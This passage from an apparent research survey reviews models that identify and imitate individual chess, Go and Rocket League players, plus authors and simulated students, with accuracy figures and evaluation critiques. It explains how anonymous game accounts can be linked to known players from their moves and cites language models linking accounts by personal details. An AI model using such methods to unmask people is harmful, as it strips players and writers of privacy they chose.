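The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. Training adjusts the numbers w and b along with the network. The loss is low when the game is much closer to its own player's average than to anyone else's. Suppose there are three players, w is 10 and b is −5. If the cosine is 0.8 for the right player and 0.5 and 0.2 for the others, the loss is 0.05. If it falls to 0.5 for the right player, tying with one of the others, the loss rises to 0.72. The average for the game's own player excludes that game, because including it would automatically make the two vectors similar.

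To identify someone, the method needs reference games by each candidate and query games by the unknown player. It averages each set into a vector and picks the candidate whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the query vector. Adding a candidate requires some reference games but no training. The tests used 100 reference and 100 query games, although accuracy began to level off at about 50 of each.

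### How well the vectors identify players

The network trained on 63.7 million Blitz games by 16,181 Lichess players with average ratings between 1000 and 2000. In the main test, it received only the moves from move 15 on, counting a turn by each side as one move. It picked the right player out of 2,844 candidates 86.0% of the time for players it had not trained on and 85.3% for those it had. The similar accuracy shows that the differences it learned between players also apply to players outside its training data.

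Accuracy fell as the pool grew, to 73.7% among 9,465 players and 54.0% among 41,184. Even the last figure is far above chance, since a random guess would be right about once in 41,000 attempts. For the 400 players with individual models, the vectors reached 95.3% accuracy from move 15 on, compared with 55.2% for the individual models.

Differences in rating cannot explain these results. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* includes tests that each drew all their candidates from one 100-point rating band. The network identified 96.8% of 340 players in the 1700s, 92.6% of 487 in the 1800s and 92.5% of 522 in the 1900s. Accuracy was about as high as among the 400 players of mixed ratings, but it would have fallen sharply if the network had relied mainly on skill.

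The best players were much harder to identify. The team tested 408 players from the Lichess and Chess.com leaderboards against a pool of 2,157 candidates. Using only moves from move 15 on, the network identified the right player 30.8% of the time. Adding 2,844 amateurs to the pool lowered accuracy only to 30.1%, so the network rarely confused top players with amateurs. Training a network only on top players' games lowered accuracy to 10.6%, probably because it had far fewer games to learn from.

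Some of these errors may have identified the right person. If the same person appeared on both leaderboards, the network could have picked that person's other account, and the test would have counted this as a mistake.

### Style or opening habits

Many players keep to a few openings, and observers often use those openings to guess who is behind a strong anonymous account. The 2021 study therefore included a baseline that uses only the player's first five moves in whatever part of each game it is given. It records each move's starting square and destination, but not the board position, and averages these records over the player's games.

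| Candidates and moves used | Five-move baseline | Individual models | Game vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 players, whole games | 99.0% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| 400 players, from move 15 | 47.8% | 55.2% | 95.3% |
| 2,844 players, whole games | 92.9% | – | 97.9% |
| 2,844 players, from move 15 | 24.4% | – | 86.0% |
| 2,157 top players, whole games | 65.1% | – | 55.4% |
| 2,157 top players, from move 15 | 3.9% | – | 30.8% |

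On whole games, the baseline did slightly better than the 400 individual models and clearly better than the game vectors for top players, so the individual models' 98% success rate is not evidence by itself that they learned how people make decisions. The tests from move 15 on are more informative. In those tests, the individual models barely beat a count of five moves, while the game vectors did far better.

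Even these tests do not remove the influence of the opening. Leaving out the first moves does not change the position they led to, and the pawns and pieces at move 15 often show which opening the player chose. Several results in the 2021 study suggest that the network makes use of this:

- A network trained only on moves from move 15 on identified 39.0% of 232 players, compared with 99.3% for the main network. The team suggests that the main network draws on what it learned about openings even when it sees only later moves.
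- In a plot of top players' vectors, made from games without the opening, players with the same favourite first move lay close together.
- The team split players' games as White according to whether they began by advancing the king's pawn (e4) or the queen's pawn (d4). The two averages for one player were about as far apart as the averages of different players.

The last result is the strongest evidence that the vectors depend on openings. If they mainly represented a general style, such as a preference for attacking, the vectors for the two halves of a player's games should have been much closer to each other than to any other player's.

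There is also evidence that models learn more than a player's openings. Frisoni and colleagues compared the probabilities that their ten grandmaster models assigned to the moves in held-out games. For nine of the ten grandmasters, the model trained on that player scored best. Because this advantage continues after the opening, they conclude that the models learned real strategic preferences. Memorised moves can't be the whole explanation, but players also learn typical plans along with their openings, and these plans can shape a game long after the memorised moves end.

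A better test would take a player's query games from openings that never appear in the reference games. If the method still identified the player, it would be relying on habits that carry over between positions from different openings. On current evidence, the methods identify players by a mixture of such habits and their opening repertoire, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. The distinction matters to a player who wants to stay anonymous mainly because a repertoire is easier to change than those habits.

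### One model that identifies and imitates

Game vectors can identify players but cannot play chess. Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) built a model that can do both in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*. They started from a larger version of Maia and added 32 sets of small adjustments that all players share. Each player has a style vector of 256 numbers, which sets how strongly to apply each adjustment in different parts of the network. Given a player's vector, the model predicts that player's moves. To identify an unknown player, the team fits a new vector to that player's games and finds the most similar vector among those of known players.

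Given 100 games by one player, this method identified the right player among 47,864 candidates 94.4% of the time, in a test on 10,000 of those candidates. For 10,000 players who were new to the model, it was right 87.6% of the time, although the shared adjustments came from only 400 other players. These results support the earlier ones but are not independent of them, since Siddhartha Sen of Microsoft worked on both projects. The tests appear to include the openings, so the 94.4% is not comparable with the 54.0% that game vectors achieved from move 15 on. The team compares its method with the two earlier ones but not with a baseline that uses only openings, which had already reached 93% in a smaller pool.

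Style vectors were also fairly stable. The team split each of 50 players' games into 50 separate sets, covering many dates and opponents, and fitted a vector to each set. Vectors from the same player were much more alike than those from different players.

Omi and colleagues applied the same method to Rocket League, a video game in which players use cars to play football. From 100 five-minute one-on-one games, it picked the right player out of 2,000 candidates 86.7% of the time. This shows that identification does not require chess openings. However, the players varied widely in skill, and the team did not report a test among players of similar strength, so differences in skill may have helped more here than in chess.

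### Unmasking an anonymous account

Serious players have good reasons to use a second account, such as trying an opening before a tournament without revealing it to future opponents, or keeping others from seeing when they are online. The 2021 study warns that its method could link such accounts, even across different sites, using fewer games than their owners would probably expect.

The published accuracies probably overstate how well players could be identified in practice. Researchers split the games of a single account at random, so the reference and query games come from the same period and were usually played for the same purpose. Someone who creates a second account to practise a new opening will play differently on it. The tests also always include the right player among the candidates, whereas an investigator usually can't be sure of this and must decide whether the best match is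 good enough.

Large pools make it difficult to decide whether to accept a match. A threshold that wrongly accepts one unrelated player in a thousand would produce about 41 false matches among 41,184 candidates. The method is more dangerous when other information has narrowed the pool, for example to the 20 players entered in a tournament.

Players already identify anonymous accounts by hand. *How to reveal the identity of an anonymous master*, a post on Lichess, describes how its writer found five of an opponent's online accounts while preparing for a game. Three were easy to find because the usernames also appeared in a database beside the opponent's full name. The writer kept looking because a player who uses different openings online than in serious games may have other, secret accounts. A reply to the post notes that young players are harder to trace because there is less public information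 about them. A method that needs only moves would remove some of that protection if the young player has enough games under a known name for comparison.

Changing openings is a partial defence. The split between e4 and d4 games suggests that a player who always used a different first move on a second account would be much harder to match. But this takes effort, and it defeats the purpose of an account meant for practising one's real repertoire. An unusual choice of openings on a known account can also make an opponent suspect that the player has another account, as the Lichess post shows.

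Commercial software has begun to offer related features. The page of ChessBase's *Can Artificial Intelligence identify your playing style?* (2022) carries an advertisement for version 18 of the company's software, which lists analysis of playing style and preparation for opponents by matching Lichess games. The advertisement does not mention identifying anonymous accounts from their moves.

Some readers of that article ridiculed the idea that chess could threaten anyone's privacy. The harm in chess is usually small, which is partly why the researchers chose it. They are more concerned that similar methods might apply to records such as driving behaviour and mobile phone locations. Alexandra Wood, a lawyer at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told *Science*, in an article that ChessBase excerpted, that responsible studies of this kind are useful because they reveal an important way people can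 lose privacy. The researchers were cautious about releasing their trained network and full training code, and asked people to request access.

Written text can expose people through the details they mention. Firstpost describes research in which language models linked anonymous accounts to real identities using details such as a dog's name and the park where its owner walks it. Chess players have to reveal their moves to play, whereas careful writers can leave out such details.

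### Practising against a copy

A copy of a player raises ethical questions even when everyone knows who owns each account. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a mimetic model as one trained on a specific person's data to simulate that person's behaviour in new situations. It distinguishes the target, who is copied, from the creator, who builds the model, the operator, who uses it, and the interactor, who deals with it. In chess, the target's next opponent could be both operator and interactor.

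Players have always studied their opponents' published games. With a model that imitates an opponent, they could also set up any position, see the likely reply, and try different moves. They could have a strong engine play thousands of games against the model to find weaknesses that no person would think to test. McIlroy-Young and colleagues consider it an open question whether this works better than ordinary preparation. If it does, players without access to such a model would be at a disadvantage.

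Current copies are too inaccurate to predict a whole game. If the individual models' 56.4% accuracy for players with at least 20,000 games applied equally to every move, a copy would predict five replies in a row about 6% of the time, compared with 4% for the nearest Maia network. The copies are least useful against grandmasters, whose opponents have the most reason to prepare. A copy could still show which positions a player tends to handle badly. The fine-tuning study proposes using individual models to find mistakes that one player makes more often than others do, so the player can work on them. An opponent could use the same information to decide which positions to aim for.

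Games on Lichess are public, so consent is a harder problem than access. Players can expect others to look at their games, but they have not necessarily agreed to let someone build an opponent that plays like them. *Mimetic Models* argues that even a model trained only on public data may require consent, because it can reveal patterns that a person reading the same games would miss. The computation needed to copy a player offers little protection, since Omi and colleagues trained their copies in about 13 seconds of processor time per player.

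*Mimetic Models* also considers copies that take a person's place. Leading players have charged up to tens of thousands of dollars for a single game, and an organiser might offer a game against a cheap copy instead. Copies can also affect reputations. If a model of Bobby Fischer lost to a model of Anatoly Karpov, people might think less of Fischer, even though their planned 1975 match never took place. This risk can grow as copies improve, because people are more likely to blame the player for a copy's mistakes if the copy is usually accurate.

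Consent is much less of a problem when people copy themselves. A coach could let many students practise against a model of the coach's own play and charge less than for a personal game. The coach would still have to tell students they were playing a model, and would have reason to want a faithful one, since students would judge the coach by its moves.

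## Testing whether an imitation behaves like its target, in chess and elsewhere

In tests of move-matching accuracy, the model predicts each move from the position the human reached, regardless of its earlier predictions. If it predicts a retreat where the player captured, the test counts one error and continues from the position after the capture. In a real game, the model would play the retreat and have to continue from a position the player never reached.

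### How a copy drifts away from its target

An accurate copy can still leave the recorded game, since the player might also choose differently on another day. If it sampled from the right probabilities in every position, it would produce the same distribution of games as its target. A copy starts to drift from its target when its probabilities are slightly wrong. Suppose a player always chooses the French Defence when White opens with the king's pawn, but the copy gives that reply a probability of 97%. In three out of a hundred such games, the copy enters an opening for which it has no examples of the player's moves. It then has to rely on what similar players do, which makes it more likely to play further moves that its target would not.

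Suppose a copy makes an uncharacteristic move 1% of the time in positions typical of its target, and 5% of the time once it has made one. If a tester returned it to a typical position after each such move, it would average 0.4 uncharacteristic moves in 40. Without those resets, it would average about 0.7. Over 80 moves the averages are 0.8 and 1.8, so the number of extra uncharacteristic moves caused by drift grows faster than the length of the game.

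*Learning to Imitate with Less* points out that many imitation methods need states similar to those in their training data, which chess cannot guarantee after the early game. Starting from a population model helps, because other people's games cover many positions that the target's do not. But accuracy on single moves is still a poor measure of how closely a model imitates its target over whole games, as Allie's results against strong players showed.

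Omi and colleagues played whole games between copies of chess players, but only to measure strength. They took 100 pairs of a weaker and a stronger player and blended each pair's style vectors in different proportions. Each blend played 1,000 games against the copy of the stronger player. The blend's win rate rose roughly linearly with the stronger player's share, to about half. The vectors therefore control strength smoothly, but the experiment does not show that either copy's games resemble those of the person it imitates.

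### Comparing distributions of moves

If a player's choices vary, researchers can compare a copy's moves with the player's as a whole instead of one by one. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, made this comparison for 16 famous players, from Capablanca to Anand. The paper calls them all world champions, though only half held the title. For each player, the team added a new vector to Maia-2, initialized it from the model's vector for players rated above 2000, and trained only the new vector. They kept a fifth of each player's games for testing.

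To compare two sets of moves, they first describe each move by the board before and after it, which takes 2,304 numbers. A neural network compresses these to 128 numbers. A further procedure, UMAP, turns them into a point on a flat map, keeping similar moves close together where it can. The team lays a 15-by-15 grid over the map and records the share of moves that fall in each of its 225 cells. This gives one distribution, P, for the player and another, Q, for the model. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each lies from their average, M:

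$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they share no outcomes. Suppose a player captures 60% of the time and retreats 40% of the time, while a model always captures. The average of the two distributions is 80% captures and 20% retreats. The player's sum is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.2), or 0.15. The model's is log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32. The divergence is the average of these two sums, 0.24.

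The team compared everything with the player's training games. In the last row of the table, a Monte Carlo tree search with 100 simulations chose the moves.

| Moves compared with the player's training games | Average divergence | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own test games | 0.046 | – |
| Maia-2, above 2000 | 0.159 | 45.0% |
| Maia-2 with the player's vector | 0.141 | 45.5% |
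| Maia-2 with the player's vector and search | 0.101 | 26.3% |

Search lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points but brought the distribution closer to the player's in all 16 cases. The divergence measure also distinguishes real players. It was at most 0.069 between a player's own training and test games, and at least 0.101 between two different players. The average copy with search is still as far from its target as the two most similar players are from each other.

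Sogliuzzo and colleagues suggest that search may favour moves typical of the target even when they differ from the move played. Another explanation is that search may lower the divergence merely by making the model's moves more varied, without improving its imitation of the player's style. Without search, the team's models always play their top choice, which leaves out a player's less common moves. In the two-outcome case, a model that tossed a coin between capturing and retreating would have a divergence of 0.007, far lower than the 0.24 of the model that always captures, yet it would have learned nothing about when the player captures and would match fewer moves. Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that search and the compression to a map may smooth the distributions. Sampling from the model without search would be a good control, since it restores variety without adding any calculation.

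A further check would compare each copy with the other 15 players. In the reported figures, search moved Tal's copy closer to Tal, but it might have moved the copy as much toward Petrosian, making it more like a grandmaster in general. Some of the differences between the real players may also come from their era, because players of the same era tended to have similar distributions and opening fashions change.

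The 19-point loss of accuracy is suspicious, because Jacob and colleagues found that a search of 50 visits with similar settings could slightly improve Maia's predictions for players in the 1900 band. The loss suggests that the search relied on poor estimates from Maia-2 of who was winning, or that it went wrong in some other way. The study also does not measure drift, because every test position came from the player's real games.

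### Withheld games between eight grandmasters

In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) studies whole games and also asks whether copies of two people can reproduce what happens when those people meet. Hanna chose eight elite players who had often faced one another, including Magnus Carlsen, Hikaru Nakamura and Fabiano Caruana. Each copy learned only from its player's games against players outside the group. Hanna withheld all 1,609 games between the eight, which cover 28 pairs with 25 to 131 games each.

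The published Maia-3 might already have trained on some games between the eight, so Hanna trained a network of the same design from scratch. It learned from Lichess games, excluding the eight players' known accounts, and then from broadcasts of elite tournament games in which none of them took part. Hanna then tried two ways of fitting this generic network to a player:

- The rating-vector method replaces the player's rating vector with a learned list of 128 numbers.
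- The re-ranking method takes the network's five most likely moves and raises or lowers the score of each according to how well it fits a style vector of 32 numbers.

With both methods, each of the eight players' own vectors predicted that player's moves in other games against outsiders better than any of the other seven vectors did, but the differences were tiny. With the rating-vector method, the recorded move became only about 0.7% more likely than under the generic network.

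The copies then played 10,000 games per pair, half with each colour. Hanna repeated this with the generic network in place of one copy or both. Stockfish evaluated the five candidate moves to keep the copies from playing too weakly. A move 100 centipawns worse than the best had its probability cut by a factor of about seven before sampling. On separate data, this correction reduced the differences between players, so it may have hidden some of their style.

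Hanna compared the simulated games with the real ones by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If a player wins 30% of the real games, draws 50% and loses 20%, and the copies produce 20%, 60% and 20%, the distance is 0.1. Hanna also compared the distributions of opening families, such as the Sicilian Defence. After seeing the first results, Hanna combined the two methods as well.

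| Method | Results, generic networks | Results, copies | Openings, generic networks | Openings, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating vector | 0.164 | 0.150 | 0.554 | 0.537 |
| Re-ranking | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.555 | 0.437 |
| Combined | 0.163 | 0.152 | 0.554 | 0.444 |

Re-ranking brought the openings closer to the real ones for 27 of the 28 pairs but did not improve the results. The rating vectors slightly improved the results for 22 pairs.

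The improvement in openings depends on matching each copy to the right player. With re-ranking, the correct assignment of the eight copies to the eight names gave the closest match of all 40,320 possible assignments. When Hanna replaced one player in a pair with another of the eight, the correct pairing was closer about 90% of the time. Game results were much less specific to the players. Even with the rating vectors, the correct pairing was closer in only 60% of these comparisons.

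Part of every distance in the table comes from the small number of real games. Hanna estimated this part by treating the simulated distribution as the truth and drawing samples as small as the real ones. For openings, such samples would differ from the simulated distribution by 0.381 on average with the generic networks and by 0.319 with the re-ranking copies. The second figure is lower because the copies' openings are less varied. Subtracting these figures from the measured distances is a crude correction that leaves 0.174 for the generic networks and 0.118 for the copies. On this estimate, about half of the apparent gain in openings remains.

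Players settle on an opening family within a few moves, before a copy has had much time to drift. Success in matching openings fits the earlier finding that they identify players well. Results depend on the whole game, but they mostly reflect relative strength, which the Stockfish correction directly affects. The copies also cannot resign or agree to a draw, which matters in games between elite players. The re-ranking method can only choose from the generic network's top five moves, which included the human's move 95% of the time. If moves were independent, all of a player's moves in a 40-move game would be available to the copy only about 13% of the time.

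Hanna cannot say how much of the remaining gap comes from flaws in the copies and how much from behaviour specific to a particular pair of players. For example, grandmasters prepare openings for particular opponents, and their games against other opponents may not show that preparation. Better copies would close the gap only if flaws in the individual models cause it.

### Go

Go is the closest match to chess for studying imitation. Both players see the whole board, servers rank players by their results, and large archives of games exist. But Go players have many more moves to choose from, with 361 on an empty board compared with 20 at the start of a chess game.

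In July 2024, KataGo, a strong open-source Go engine, gained a network for predicting human moves. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, the network covers players of all ranks and can also predict professionals' moves for a chosen year. Amateur ranks run from about 20 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan.

*Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves* (Hsueh and Ikeda, 2024) reports that the HumanSL network behaves much like Maia on single moves. It predicts players best when set to a rank near theirs, and its accuracy rises from 40% at 16 kyu to 56% at 9 dan. But its perplexity is about 10 at 16 kyu and 4 at 9 dan, so weak Go players' moves are much harder to predict than chess players' moves.

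A larger problem appeared when the network played whole games. The team set it to three ranks and had it play 200 games at each rank against a program of about the same strength. A faithful imitation of a rank should win about half of its games.

| Rank setting | Wins playing the top choice | Wins when sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kyu | 82.5% | 28.0% |
| 3 kyu | 97.5% | 38.5% |
| 2 dan | 96.0% | 24.5% |

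Hsueh and Ikeda suggest that sampling loses games through occasional terrible moves, as it can in chess. The long list of possible moves probably makes this worse, because small errors in the probabilities of hundreds of bad moves can add up. Temperatures between 0.83 and 0.95 brought the win rates to about 50%, but the best value differed between ranks without any clear pattern. The opponents were programs whose ranks may not correspond exactly to the network's, so games against people could need different temperatures.

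The network also does not reproduce the human habit of replying close to the opponent's last move. Distance here is the sum of the horizontal distance, the vertical distance and the larger of the two. Players at 16 kyu moved an average of 6.6 from the previous move, while the network's sampled moves in the same positions averaged 11.6. Giving nearby moves more weight raised accuracy by 6.8 percentage points at 16 kyu and by 1.5 at 9 dan. Hsueh and Ikeda write that the network, unlike Maia, does not receive earlier positions. If so, the extra weight supplies some of the missing history, which would fit Monroe and colleagues' finding that history helps most with weaker chess players.

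The correction made the network much more accurate on single moves, but its strength over whole games was almost as wrong as before. When it sampled its moves, it still won only between 29% and 37% of games.

For the strongest players, the results in Go agree with those in chess. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis* compares the human-like network's predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading", and says they become less accurate at high dan ranks. Combining them with those of KataGo's self-play network raised accuracy on professional games from 2022 from 56.6% to 58.6%.

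*Matilda* repeats its chess experiment in Go, using KataGo's human network and a KataGo search in place of Maia-3 and Stockfish. Evaluations from the search lowered the loss by 1.8% for professionals of 2014–15 and by 2.2% for those of 2025, but made almost no difference for strong amateurs. The first group played before AlphaGo, so they could not have memorised its moves or those of later engines. This strengthens the case that search helps to predict experts because experts calculate. The evidence is more limited than in chess because each professional model trained on only 40,000 decisions, compared with millions for chess.

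### Rocket League

In Rocket League, the car-football video game, Omi and colleagues had the positions and speeds of both cars and the ball, so the model's input could include the state of play. The actions are harder to model because each one sets eight controls at once, which gives 1,944 combinations, and the recordings contain 24 to 27 such decisions a second. The team also had to reconstruct some missing steering inputs for cars in the air. Most players in the full data set had five games or fewer, so the personal vectors cover 2,000 players with 100 games each.

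In Rocket League, a player's vector raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%, where a prediction counts as correct only if all eight controls match. In chess, the same method raised accuracy somewhat more, from 54.4% to 59.0%. The two accuracies are not directly comparable, because Rocket League players often hold a control for much longer than a twenty-fifth of a second, so a useful baseline for that game would repeat the last input.

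A five-minute match contains about 7,500 decisions, so an imitation has far more chances to drift from its target than in chess. Whether it does is unknown, because the team found that simulating whole matches would take too many resources.

### Authors and survey respondents

Unlike a chess player, a writer chooses among tens of thousands of options, and what the writer knows or intends is not on the page. When Maia4All's method was tested on authors, there was also very little text from each new author. Starting from similar prolific authors lowered the average loss only from 2.77 to 2.76, about 0.5%.

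*Learning to Imitate with Less* presents some of the matches as signs of real stylistic similarity. Herbert Strang and Richard Stead, who wrote adventure stories for young readers, matched Robert Louis Stevenson and Anthony Hope, and the match lowered their loss by 0.9%. But Ray Bradbury matched Emerson Hough, who wrote westerns, and August Strindberg, and the loss fell by the same 0.9%. A plausible match is therefore weak evidence that the method has found an author's style. The network that finds the matches could tell the 100 prolific authors apart 94.7% of the time, but it may have relied partly on what they wrote about. The test also measures only how well the model predicts the next token of real text. Having the model write a page and asking readers whose it seems to be would be closer to playing a whole game.

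In a study that Hanna describes, Park and colleagues used interviews and surveys to build language-model agents of 1,052 real people, then tested the agents on held-out survey questions. Because people do not always repeat their own answers, the researchers compared the agents' performance with how consistently participants answered two weeks apart. The agents reached 86% of that level. Most chess models of individual players have no such comparison, and a score of 56% is hard to judge without knowing how often the player would repeat the same moves. However, the agents answered separate questions, which is more like predicting single moves than holding a conversation.

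### Language models as weaker students

Teachers and test designers would like simulated students who make realistic mistakes, and they can prompt a language model to act like someone who knows little trigonometry. But that description doesn't specify a particular group of students or the errors they would make, unlike a chess rating of 1100, which measures skill and refers to a large group of players whose moves anyone can look up.

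In the studies that *Playing Dumb* summarises, how faithfully language models imitate a given level varies between models and between proficiency scales. Simulated novices may also keep using expert reasoning, much as Maia-2 at low ratings keeps information about threats without using it. Researchers could check Maia-2 against exact facts about the board, but there is no comparable list of what a student knows.

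Matching real students' error rates on separate questions does not show that a simulated student behaves like them, just as predicting single moves accurately does not show that a chess model plays like its target. Suppose that 40% of students believe a fraction is larger when its denominator is larger, and that this makes them get two questions wrong. A simulated student that failed each question 40% of the time, independently, would match the real error rate on each. But it would get both wrong only 16% of the time, compared with 40% for real students, so a teacher using it to practise spotting the misconception would seldom see the pattern.
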